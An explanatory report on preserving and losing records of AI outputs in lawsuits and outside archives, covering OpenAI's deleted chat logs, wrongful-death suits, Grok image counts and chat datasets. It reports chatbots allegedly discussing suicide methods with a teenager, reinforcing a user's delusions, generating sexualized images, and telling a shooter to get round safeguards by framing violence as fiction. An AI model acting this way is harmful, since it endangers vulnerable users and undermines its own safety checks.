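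The publishers' most serious accusation is that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. They say Project Giraffe had already built tools to strip personal details from chats and test them for copied text, and that OpenAI had searched its API logs for examples of regurgitation listed in the Times' complaint. If a monthly search was feasible in January 2025, the court could have ordered that instead, and OpenAI could have kept deleting most chats on schedule. Users would have kept more privacy, and the publishers might have had better evidence.

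OpenAI replied in mid-August 2026, accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. It argued that the publishers had mischaracterized events and based their sanctions request on practices that are routine in a hard-fought case, according to the Mealey's article *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

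OpenAI had answered parts of the accusation earlier, telling the court that the Giraffe analysis addressed a different, though closely related, question. It also said that the 78 million chats came from the same pool of conversations as the 20 million sample and were not representative. OpenAI's answer has some merit, because testing a prepared set of chats for copied text is a far smaller job than unpacking and scanning tens of billions of logs. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI could not have searched each month's logs while they were still in searchable tables.

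OpenAI, in turn, says the Times secretly deleted records of Times employees' extensive use of OpenAI's models, and that nobody disputed this in court. In November 2024, the publishers' saved searches disappeared from a machine that OpenAI had provided. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI said the Times had requested the change that caused the loss and only needed to run the searches again.

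Outsiders can check little of this because much of the evidence is redacted. For example, the publishers write that OpenAI considered obeying the preservation order, decided that it would be hard, and took no steps. They are summarizing Monaco's testimony, which is redacted, so readers can't tell whether the summary is fair. The results of a court-ordered search for signs of spoliation and the percentages of chats deleted are also redacted.

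Some facts are better established. The orders and their dates are public, and the figure of 731,402 comes from an email by OpenAI's own lawyers, who had no motive to inflate it. Wang also found in April 2026, according to Law360, that Monaco had come unprepared to an earlier session of sworn questioning and that OpenAI's lawyers had impeded it with a "pattern of repeated objections." She had made no finding on whether OpenAI complied with the preservation order, saying only that there was an "ongoing issue" about "how and whether" it had.

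### How deletion biases a count

The missing logs matter because OpenAI is using the surviving ones in its defense. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on September 4, reports that the company's expert searched the sample of 20 million logs for the publishers' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim regurgitation, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The agreement between the two sides' experts is only limited reassurance, because searches of surviving logs miss whatever users deleted.

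The publishers have argued that infringing chats were deleted at a higher rate than others, Ars Technica reported in January 2026. An invented example shows what that would do. Suppose there are 1,000,000 chats and 1,000 of them contain copied articles, a true rate of 0.10%. Users delete 60% of the chats with copied articles, perhaps because some had been trying to get around a paywall, and 10% of the rest. That leaves 400 relevant chats and 899,100 others. An expert who searches every surviving chat will measure

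$$\frac{400}{400 + 899{,}100} \approx 0.044\%$$

The measured rate is less than half the true one, though nobody has miscounted. A larger sample doesn't help, because it comes from the same survivors. When relevant chats are rare, the general rule is approximately

$$\text{measured rate} \approx \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{share of relevant chats that survive}}{\text{share of other chats that survive}}$$

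If users deleted both kinds equally often, the fraction would be 1 and the measured rate would be about right, no matter how many chats they deleted. To correct for a bias, the expert needs to know how many relevant chats users deleted, which is very hard to learn afterward. Replacing each deleted chat with a surviving one, as OpenAI did, restores the sample's size but doesn't remove the bias.

A bias as large as the one in the example would mean that the true rate was about 0.00027% instead of OpenAI's 0.00012%, which is still tiny. For the true rate to reach one chat in 10,000, chats with copied text would have to be about 83 times less likely to survive than other chats. The million replaced chats could not easily have changed the figure much either, because they would have had to contain about 24 cases of regurgitation, 20 times the rate in the sample, to double the count.

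The older chats offer a partial check on whether deletions during the lawsuit hid a great deal of copying. OpenAI had copied 78 million of them by June 2023, so deletions by users or the company after the lawsuit began could not have affected that set. The experts on both sides alleged 68 regurgitations in 108 million conversations, according to PPC Land. That total appears to combine the sample of 20 million with the 88 million older logs. The combined rate is about 0.00006%, half the rate in the sample alone. If deletions had hidden much copying, the older logs should show a higher rate than the sample, but they appear to show a lower one. The check is rough, since the models changed over time and the experts may have searched the sets differently.

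So word-for-word copying probably isn't common in the deleted chats. But at a rate of 0.00012%, ten billion chats would still contain about 12,000 instances.

The missing chats could matter much more for grounding, in which ChatGPT fetches web pages. The publishers say the older logs contain no grounded chats, so the sample of 20 million is their main evidence. They also say that OpenAI's substitutions left grounded chats underrepresented in the sample. Their expert's figures are blacked out, and the public record gives no way to estimate the size of the effect.

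Both sides also ran experiments that don't depend on old logs. OpenAI's expert prompted its models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts, some on models OpenAI never released, and, by OpenAI's account, extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles at issue. Such tests can show what a model is able to reproduce, but not what it gave users in 2023.

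### What the court must decide

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence in US federal courts. It applies only if a party should have kept the information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the information can't be recovered or replaced by gathering more evidence. If the loss hurt the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The harshest penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge may then presume the lost material was unfavorable to that party, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against that party.

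The compressed logs fit this rule poorly, because OpenAI still has them and could decompress them at some expense. The deleted logs fit it better, since the publishers say OpenAI has told them it can't restore those.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI had to keep chats that its users had chosen to delete. The publishers say it did, because a company facing a lawsuit must suspend routine deletion, and the Times reminded OpenAI of this in January 2024. OpenAI says that keeping the chats would have broken its promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. Both positions are reasonable, and honoring a user's request is weak evidence of an intent to hide anything. The evidence of intent would be much stronger if, as the publishers allege, OpenAI knowingly gave the court false information about its search tools while the deletions continued.

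The publishers also invoke a separate part of Rule 37 that covers disobeying court orders and doesn't require proof of intent. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations, while still letting the publishers use it for limited purposes. They also want her to find that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and grounding, tell the jury so, and make OpenAI pay their costs. Given the figures above, barring OpenAI from using the sample would be easier to justify than a finding of systematic word-for-word copying, which the surviving logs do not support.

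No ruling on the motion had appeared publicly by early December 2026. The dispute has already delayed part of the case. In September, the publishers asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial, but they pressed their claims about ChatGPT's outputs and grounding only against Microsoft. They wrote that the same claims against OpenAI would have to wait until the court had dealt with the request for sanctions.

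## Chat records in lawsuits over deaths and injuries

A bereaved family usually needs the chats of one person, who can no longer log in or give consent, whereas the newspapers suing OpenAI needed millions of strangers' chats. Up to four copies of the dead person's chats may exist, each controlled by different people.

| Copy | Who can open it | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Anyone who can unlock the phone or computer | Deleted chats, hidden instructions, safety flags |
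| Account | Anyone who can log in, unless the company has closed the account | The same |
| Company | The company's staff; others with its agreement, a warrant or a court order | Whatever has expired or been deleted |
| Court | The judge and the parties; the public only if the file is unsealed | Whatever neither side filed |

### Families who found the chats

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to role-play characters on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Her complaint quoted chats the family found after his death.

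The company told CBS News that the boy had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them sexually explicit, which the app allowed. A screenshot looks much the same whether the model or the boy wrote the final wording, so the family's copy could not show who wrote it. The company's record of edits might, but the family would then be relying on evidence kept by the defendant.

Character Technologies argued that chatbot responses were protected speech, a defense that doesn't depend on what the chatbot wrote. The judge did not rule that they were. She also allowed the claims to treat the chatbot as a product because they concerned its design (Austin, 2026, *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?*).

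Garcia had only some of her son's chats. She told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see his last messages because the company claimed they were confidential trade secrets. In January 2026 the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others, so there will be no trial at which those messages might have been disclosed.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. That August, The New York Times reported that his father had looked through his phone for an explanation and found it in ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI for themselves and as "successors-in-interest", a term in California law for people who take over a dead person's claims. That status lets them sue on his behalf but does not by itself give them his password or OpenAI's logs.

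The family's copy seems to have been extensive. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* times one message on the day he died at 4:33 a.m., and it counts his chats at a few dozen a day in January and more than 300 a day by April. A handful of screenshots would not have been enough to make that count. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

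OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a "full reading" of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused the teenager's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said the complaint quoted the chats selectively. It filed the transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's account against the full record.

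Both summaries could be accurate. A chatbot could recommend help 100 times over seven months, among thousands of messages, and still give dangerous answers on the last night. To judge between the two sides, a reader would need the full transcript, because only the transcript shows when ChatGPT made the 100 referrals and what it wrote next.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's own systems tracked their son's decline and never stopped it. Even a complete transcript would not include the evidence for this, because safety scores and flags do not appear on a user's screen. That evidence has to come from the company's logs.

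### When the victim never had an account

Stein-Erik Soelberg used ChatGPT for months before he killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. Adams had never used ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced Soelberg's delusions and directed them at her.

The estate's evidence came mostly from Soelberg himself. He had posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his chats, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). In the videos, ChatGPT tells him that he isn't mentally ill and agrees that people are conspiring against him. The complaint relies on "conversations posted to social media", as quoted in *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (Courthouse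 News, 2025).

But the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. The estate says OpenAI declined to provide the full history. TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025) adds that, according to the complaint, the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement. In its public statement, OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and promised to review the filings, but did not address the allegation about the chats or the rest of the complaint.

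The videos are good evidence that ChatGPT wrote the sentences they show, but much weaker evidence for the estate's claim that it never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. A man who believed he was being watched would probably film only the replies that agreed with him. The missing chats could also be worse than the public ones, particularly those from his last days. Press reports also disagree on the date of the deaths. Courthouse News gives August 3 and says police found the bodies two days later, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) gives August 5. The time of his last message might help narrow down the date.

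OpenAI probably still has most of the record, but the estate has difficulty getting access to it. Soelberg died while the preservation order in the copyright case was in force, so even chats he deleted that summer should have survived.

Adams' estate has no obvious right to her son's account. His own estate has a better claim to it, and on December 29, 2025, it filed a separate federal lawsuit over his suicide. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that case in favor of the one in state court. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ for suicide and for violence against others. The two estates may therefore need different parts of the same chat history and different internal records.

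Most US states have adopted some version of a model law on dead people's digital property, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. It generally lets an executor obtain the contents of private messages only if the dead person had agreed, for example in a will. A teenager is unlikely to have left instructions either way. Executors can get other digital files more easily. The act's drafters had email in mind, and it isn't settled whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a private message.

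If heirs ask for the chats and don't get them, they can seek a court order. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case and the Adams estate's case in one coordinated proceeding, which Austin says includes twelve cases against OpenAI. One judge hears all the coordinated cases, so a ruling on access to chats could affect many families.

A court can act quickly in an emergency. In April 2026 a woman identified only as Doe sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fueled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a request for an emergency order, asked that OpenAI preserve his complete chat logs and hand them over. On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn gave the company until April 17 to provide her lawyers with copies, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge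 Says* (2026).

Doe, like Adams, was not the user. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system shut down the man's account in August 2025, under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day after a review. If the logs contain the names of his targets, as she says, they would show what the employee could have seen. The order also gave her lawyers a living man's private conversations before she had proved anything. That is a serious intrusion, though it is easier to justify when the person requesting the logs may be in danger.

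Police and prosecutors can obtain chat records in other ways. Florida prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University before they opened a criminal investigation, according to the Florida Attorney General. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI also contacted the FBI on its own initiative about a Florida user who repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend, and he later pleaded guilty.

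Defendants can use the same records against the person who says he was harmed. A teenager known in court papers as R.K.C. sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history. In one chat he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. One of his lawyers' partners said the messages did not affect the outcome. Still, if a family demands a complete record, the other side will probably read it too.

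### Unsealing the Tumbler Ridge logs

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized to the town because the company had not told the police about the banned account. Victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California.

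The plaintiffs had evidently seen the shooter's chat logs, since they proposed redactions to them. The dispute was over whether the public could see them too. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that it could, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). US court files are normally open, and she held that the three reasons OpenAI and Altman gave were not specific and compelling enough to outweigh that tradition.

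One was the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts companies' disclosure of the messages they carry or store for their users. The law has exceptions for search warrants and for consent, but none for an ordinary demand in a civil lawsuit. People who sue therefore usually have to get emails from the sender or the recipient rather than from the email company. If the act covered ChatGPT, families would face the same obstacle. There is a case for covering it, because a user sends text over a network to a company that stores it. But the act also lets a message's recipient consent to disclosure, and OpenAI is arguably the recipient of messages sent to ChatGPT.

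Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the act applies to ChatGPT. Corley did not rule that the act doesn't apply, so another judge could decide differently after hearing a better argument.

OpenAI also pointed to the continuing investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). But the RCMP had not asked for the logs to be sealed, and the province opposed sealing them. The province is suing OpenAI, so its view isn't neutral. The lack of a request from the RCMP is harder to dismiss, because the police had good reason to tell the court if publication threatened their investigation.

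OpenAI's last argument relied on British Columbia's privacy law. Corley called the reference "vague" and noted that in more than a month no person or body in the province had claimed a privacy interest. This point is weaker than the other two, because someone Van Rootselaar mentioned in a chat may not know they were mentioned, and can hardly object to the release of a passage they have never seen.

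Corley wrote that a "blanket" request to seal was "particularly inappropriate" when so much was already known. Mother Jones, a US magazine, had published two articles in the fall about conversations that Van Rootselaar reportedly had with ChatGPT. One reported that the chatbot had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting a shooting as fiction.

Corley allowed only narrow redactions. Conversations that gave tactical advice or guidance on making explosives and other weapons will stay out of the public file for now, and the two sides have 14 days to meet about a proposal for sealing them. This makes sense, since publishing them could help another attacker. The plaintiffs also wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused. She wrote that ChatGPT's alleged answers to violent sexual prompts from a user who had identified herself as a minor were part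 of a central issue in the cases.

The release is set for December 8. Readers will then be able to compare the magazine's quotations with a copy of the logs filed in court, but they won't be able to check whether those logs are complete. Nobody outside the company can make such a comparison for Grok's deleted posts.

### Crash data from a Tesla

A driver-assistance system's record is mostly sensor data, such as speed, steering, pedal positions and camera images. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla said it didn't have such a record, but the plaintiffs showed that it did.

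On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-intersection at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

Tesla's cars can bundle the data from around a crash and send it to the company. Tesla said it could not find the bundle from this crash. The plaintiffs hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, The Washington Post reported in August 2025. The plaintiffs' experts concluded that the car had sent the bundle to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its local copy. Deleting a file often removes only the computer's pointer to it, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. Tesla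 later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

The plaintiffs argued to the Miami jury that the recovered record showed Autopilot was engaged and had not warned McGee to take over. They also accused Tesla of hiding the evidence. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, and said no car of that time could have prevented the crash. Its lawyer said the company had honestly believed it didn't have the bundle. He called its handling of the data clumsy but denied any intent to conceal it.

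That explanation is possible, because a company that receives data from a huge number of cars can fail to find one file. On August 1, 2025, the jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, $200 million of it punitive. Tesla said it would appeal. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can tell how much the missing data affected this one.

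The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account because the car's computer had survived and held traces of what it had sent. A chatbot, by contrast, runs on the company's servers. A family can use a phone to show that a conversation took place, but they usually can't tell from the phone what else the company recorded about it or whether the company still has that record.

### The cases that never reach a court

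Like the reports of deleted posts, these lawsuits can't show how often evidence is lost. Nearly all of them concern deaths or threats of violence, which attract lawyers and reporters, and in each of them some record survived.

Counts of court cases have the same flaw. A Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public cases over two years, and TechSpot notes that the real number is probably higher because much of the evidence never becomes public. The review also could not include people who had no chat records to cite. If Soelberg had kept his chats private, his mother's estate might not have known that ChatGPT was involved.

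## What outside archives capture and miss

An outside archive is a copy of AI outputs kept by someone other than the developer, the platform or the user. It can preserve outputs that the company or the user later deletes. The screenshots of Grok's posts were a poor archive of this kind. Human rights investigators have better methods, and researchers have collected millions of AI outputs. Nearly all of that material comes from public posts, volunteers, or people who may not have realized they were publishing anything.

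### Capturing a page so that it can serve as evidence

Suppose Grok replies to a stranger on X and falsely accuses a woman of a crime. She will probably take a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to forge with the editing tool built into web browsers. Hers may also omit the post's address and the surrounding posts, which others would need in order to check it.

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a stronger procedure for people investigating war crimes and other abuses. It works equally well for a Grok reply. Under OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), an investigator should:

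1. Record the web address, save the page's underlying code, and capture the full page with the date and time. OHCHR treats these three items as the minimum for court, though standards vary.
2. Save any images or videos as separate files, along with their metadata and relevant context such as comments. For Grok, the context includes the user's request and the post it responded to.
3. Note who collected the material, from which internet address and when, after synchronizing the computer's clock with a time server.
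4. Compute a hash of what was collected.
5. Keep an untouched original, work only on copies, and document everyone who handles the file. This record is the chain of custody.

OHCHR accepts a screenshot alone for an investigator's internal work. It also advises investigators to collect material immediately if a platform is likely to remove it, even before they finish verifying it. Offensive posts are among the most likely to be removed.

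The time in step 3 comes from the collector's own clock, so an opposing lawyer can suggest that the collector set the clock back. To counter this, the collector can send the hash to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the current time and never sees the file. The signature proves that the file existed by then, but not that it is genuine, since a forger can have a fake page stamped too.

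A copy fetched by a third party is better. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, runs the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. Anyone can submit an address to its Save Page Now service. The archive's own computers then retrieve the page, so neither the woman nor X controls that copy.

On X, even the address is useful. It ends in a long number that encodes when the post went up, in milliseconds since the start of 1970:

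$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{post number}}{2^{22}} \right\rfloor + 1{,}288{,}834{,}974{,}657$$

Someone who saved only the web addresses of Grok's hateful replies from July 2025 could still work out how many were posted during the 16 hours that xAI blamed on a faulty update, which they couldn't do from cropped screenshots.

### How quickly public pages disappear

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) sampled just under a million web pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 and found that about a quarter were gone by October 2023. Among pages from 2013, 38% were gone. Pew counted a page as lost only if its address returned a definite error, so rewritten pages counted as surviving.

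Social media posts disappear faster. Pew followed nearly 5 million tweets from spring 2023 and found that 3% were gone within a day, 10% within a week and 18% by mid-June. Only 12% of replies, the form in which Grok usually answers people, disappeared. These rates reflect ordinary turnover and don't account for a company removing its own bot's posts in an evening.

Web archives recover part of the loss. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked 5.4 million addresses from Pew's study and found that about 26% were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies of most of the dead pages, equal to 16% of all the addresses, so only about one address in ten was lost altogether. This result makes the archive's coverage look better than it is, because the archive has taken in recent data from Common Crawl, where Pew got many of its pages. The check also left out the tweets in Pew's study,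 which Pew could not share. The Internet Archive lists login walls, bot blocking and late discovery of pages among the limits on its coverage, and all three are common problems with AI outputs.

### Counting Grok's images

When Grok posted large numbers of sexualized images around New Year 2026, outsiders could measure its public output while it was still online. Three published counts within weeks.

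*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, draws on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 of Grok's images, collected without filtering for content. A Google model identified images of people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. The New York Times used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images, and reporters checked a selection by hand.

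| | AI Forensics | CCDH | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images examined | December 25 to January 1 | December 29 to January 8 | January 1 to 7 |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| What counted | People in minimal attire | Sexualized men, women or children | Sexualized women |
| Share found | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | None | About 3 million of 4.6 million | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million |

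CCDH's totals are extrapolations. Of its 20,000 images, 12,995 were sexualized and 101 of those probably showed children, according to The Decoder. The group multiplied each share by the number of images Grok had made, about 4.62 million, which gave 3,002,712 sexualized images and 23,338 of children. If the sample was truly random, the margin of error is roughly

$$1.96 \times N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

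where $N$ is the total number of images, $n$ the size of the sample and $p$ the share found. That works out to about 30,000 either way for all sexualized images, or 1%. For images of children it is about 4,500, or 19%, because the estimate rests on only 101 cases. A figure of "roughly 19,000 to 28,000" would be more honest than 23,338.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for mistakes by the classifier, which matter most for rare categories. If an AI model wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other images as showing a child, it would produce about 20 false cases, a fifth of the 101, unless people caught them. An error in the total would also throw off the estimates by the same proportion. The Times got its total from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X, and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

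Most of the disagreement between 41% and 65% probably comes from definitions. CCDH included men and counted anyone in swimwear, while the Times counted only women and called its estimate conservative. TechSpot cites another researcher who put the share at 85%. Coverage matters even more. Indicator reports that the detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute on December 31 in the stream it could observe, while CCDH's total averages 190 sexualized images per minute. The surge was only beginning that day, but Copyleaks was probably also seeing only a small part of what Grok posted.

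The counts also depended on how early researchers collected their data. AI Forensics collected its data on January 2, a day before X publicly promised to remove illegal content. When CCDH rechecked its sample in mid-January, only 29% of the sexualized images of children remained up, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The removals were right, but a researcher who started collecting then would have badly undercounted the images.

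The context of an edited photograph is harder to save than the image itself. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them under someone else's post, so a full record needs the original post, the request and Grok's answer. If original posts disappear at Pew's overall rate of 18% and requests at its 12% rate for replies, and the losses are independent, at least one of the two will be missing within a few months in $1 - 0.82 \times 0.88 \approx 28\%$ of cases.

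None of these counts covers images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) notes that those images could be far more explicit. The counts are also of limited use to an individual victim. AI Forensics documented the worst outputs but withheld them to avoid further harm, so a woman looking for an image of herself can't find it in the published report.

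### Incident databases

Incident databases are easier to search, but they mostly contain descriptions of AI outputs rather than the outputs themselves. The AI Incident Database groups press reports about the same event under one number. Its entry on Grok's praise of Hitler holds dozens of reports, so the reporting survives if a newspaper's page disappears. However, the entry preserves only the parts of Grok's posts that journalists quoted.

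Summaries can also introduce errors. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all 3 million images non-consensual, but CCDH did not examine Grok's prompts or the original photographs, or determine who had consented. Many of the images surely were non-consensual, but some users asked Grok to edit pictures of themselves, and nobody has measured how many.

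### Chats that users gave to researchers

Most conversations with AI systems are private, so web crawlers can't collect them. Two research groups collected conversations in 2023 by running their own chatbots.

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains more than a million conversations, collected from about 205,000 internet addresses in just over a year. The researchers offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, with no account needed, to anyone who agreed in two separate steps to let them collect and publish the chats. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from a free website where people could chat with models and compare them. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use, which many presumably did without reading them.

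These chats are much better records than screenshots because the researchers' servers logged both sides of each exchange as it happened, along with the model's name. Their weakness is in who used the sites and why.

About 30% of WildChat's conversations came from Russia, mainland China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Many of those users probably used the free site to get around the restriction. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for help with writing, mostly creative. People with medical or family problems may have stayed away because they knew strangers would read the chats, but some users still sent sensitive messages. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of users' messages, and most of those were sexual.

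The LMSYS users were often testing the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the chats as evaluation sessions, with hostile and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. Nearly half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that was the site's default. Only 7,304 were with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts that someone may have submitted by script.

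Automated traffic is a problem in WildChat too. A later version contains huge spikes in daily conversations, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, uses only data from before September 2024.

Both collections can show that a model could give a certain kind of bad answer in 2023, but not how often ordinary ChatGPT users got such answers, because the research sites didn't reproduce ChatGPT's hidden instructions and features. A family looking for one person's chats will find them only if that person used one of the research sites.

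### Chats that users exposed by sharing a link

ChatGPT lets users share a conversation through a web link. In 2025 it also offered a checkbox that let search engines find the shared chat. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a researcher's collection of these chats, and OpenAI did not dispute its size. OpenAI removed the option that summer after privacy complaints, calling it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, in *Fortune*).

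Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reports that about 110,000 complete ChatGPT conversations were still in the Wayback Machine after the chats were removed from Google. Another researcher recovered 143,000 chats from several chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Grok, according to Obsidian Security's *143,000 Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT Chats Publicly Accessible* (2025). Some contained what were, or appeared to be, working credentials for cloud services.

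An archived share page can be good evidence because it stays as it was on the day of capture, unlike a live share link. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the Wayback Machine to find share links and collected 142,808 conversations from five chatbots. The ChatGPT and Grok pages yielded the model version and the time of each message. The Claude pages yielded neither, but did yield some of the model's reasoning. Coverage was also uneven, with 102,740 conversations from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude.

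People tend to share chats that they find useful, funny or impressive. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat, less than half the rate in WildChat. In ShareGPT, an older collection of shared chats, the rate was 0.16%. The collections cover different models and years, so selection may not explain the whole difference, but one would expect it to lower the rate. People also have little reason to share a conversation in which they received dangerous medical advice and believed it.

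Consent is the harder problem. OpenAI argued that users had opted in by sharing a chat and then ticking the box. That is a reasonable defense of letting Google index the chats, but the box did not mention web archives, and Digital Digging argues that people who clicked "share" thought they were making a temporary link for a friend or colleague. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's share button did not warn users that a chat could become public.

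Yan and colleagues treat the links as voluntarily public. They had approval from an ethics board and removed names and other identifiers before releasing the data. Their argument is reasonable for someone who posted a link on Reddit, but much less so for someone who sent one to a colleague and later deleted the chat. Researchers usually can't tell from the archived page which happened. Digital Digging found one archived chat that criticized an authoritarian government and included enough context to trace the writer, so a permanent record is a danger to that person.

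### What keeps collectors out

Mark Graham, director of the Wayback Machine, told Digital Digging that OpenAI had not asked the archive to hide these chats, but that the archive would probably honor such a request from the company as "the rights holder". Hiding them would have protected many embarrassed users, but it would also have let a developer block access to an independent record of its own product's behavior without any input from a court or regulator.

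Websites can also keep an archive out from the start. In August 2025 Reddit announced that it would block the Internet Archive from its posts, comments and profiles, because AI companies had been taking Reddit's data from the archive's copies. People post their chatbot conversations on Reddit, so future collections like ShareChat will probably find fewer links.

On X, a visitor without an account can generally open a single post but can't browse the thread beneath it, and bulk access costs money. The company ended free access to its data interface in 2023 and introduced a plan that let customers read a million posts a month for $5,000. At that price, reading 4.4 million Grok posts once would cost about $22,000. Collectors who go around the interface risk a lawsuit. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X for a study of hate speech. A judge dismissed the case, but an appeal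 was pending in January 2026, The New York Times reported. CCDH still went on to count Grok's images, but the risk of a lawsuit might have deterred a smaller group.

Keeping sexual images of children as evidence can itself be a crime. US federal law has no general exemption for journalists or researchers. It offers a narrow defense to a person who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the authorities. In Britain, a person can defend themselves by proving that they had a legitimate reason. Not every edit of a child's photograph meets the legal definition, but a collector who filters nothing, as good sampling requires, may download illegal images before anyone can judge them.

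The safer course is to record the post's address, the time and the wording of the request, and to leave the image to the authorities. AI Forensics reported suspected images of minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organization whose reports platforms must prioritize under EU law.

### Researcher access under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act is meant to remove some of these obstacles. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines, including X, that the European Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gives researchers two kinds of access, both for studying systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content.

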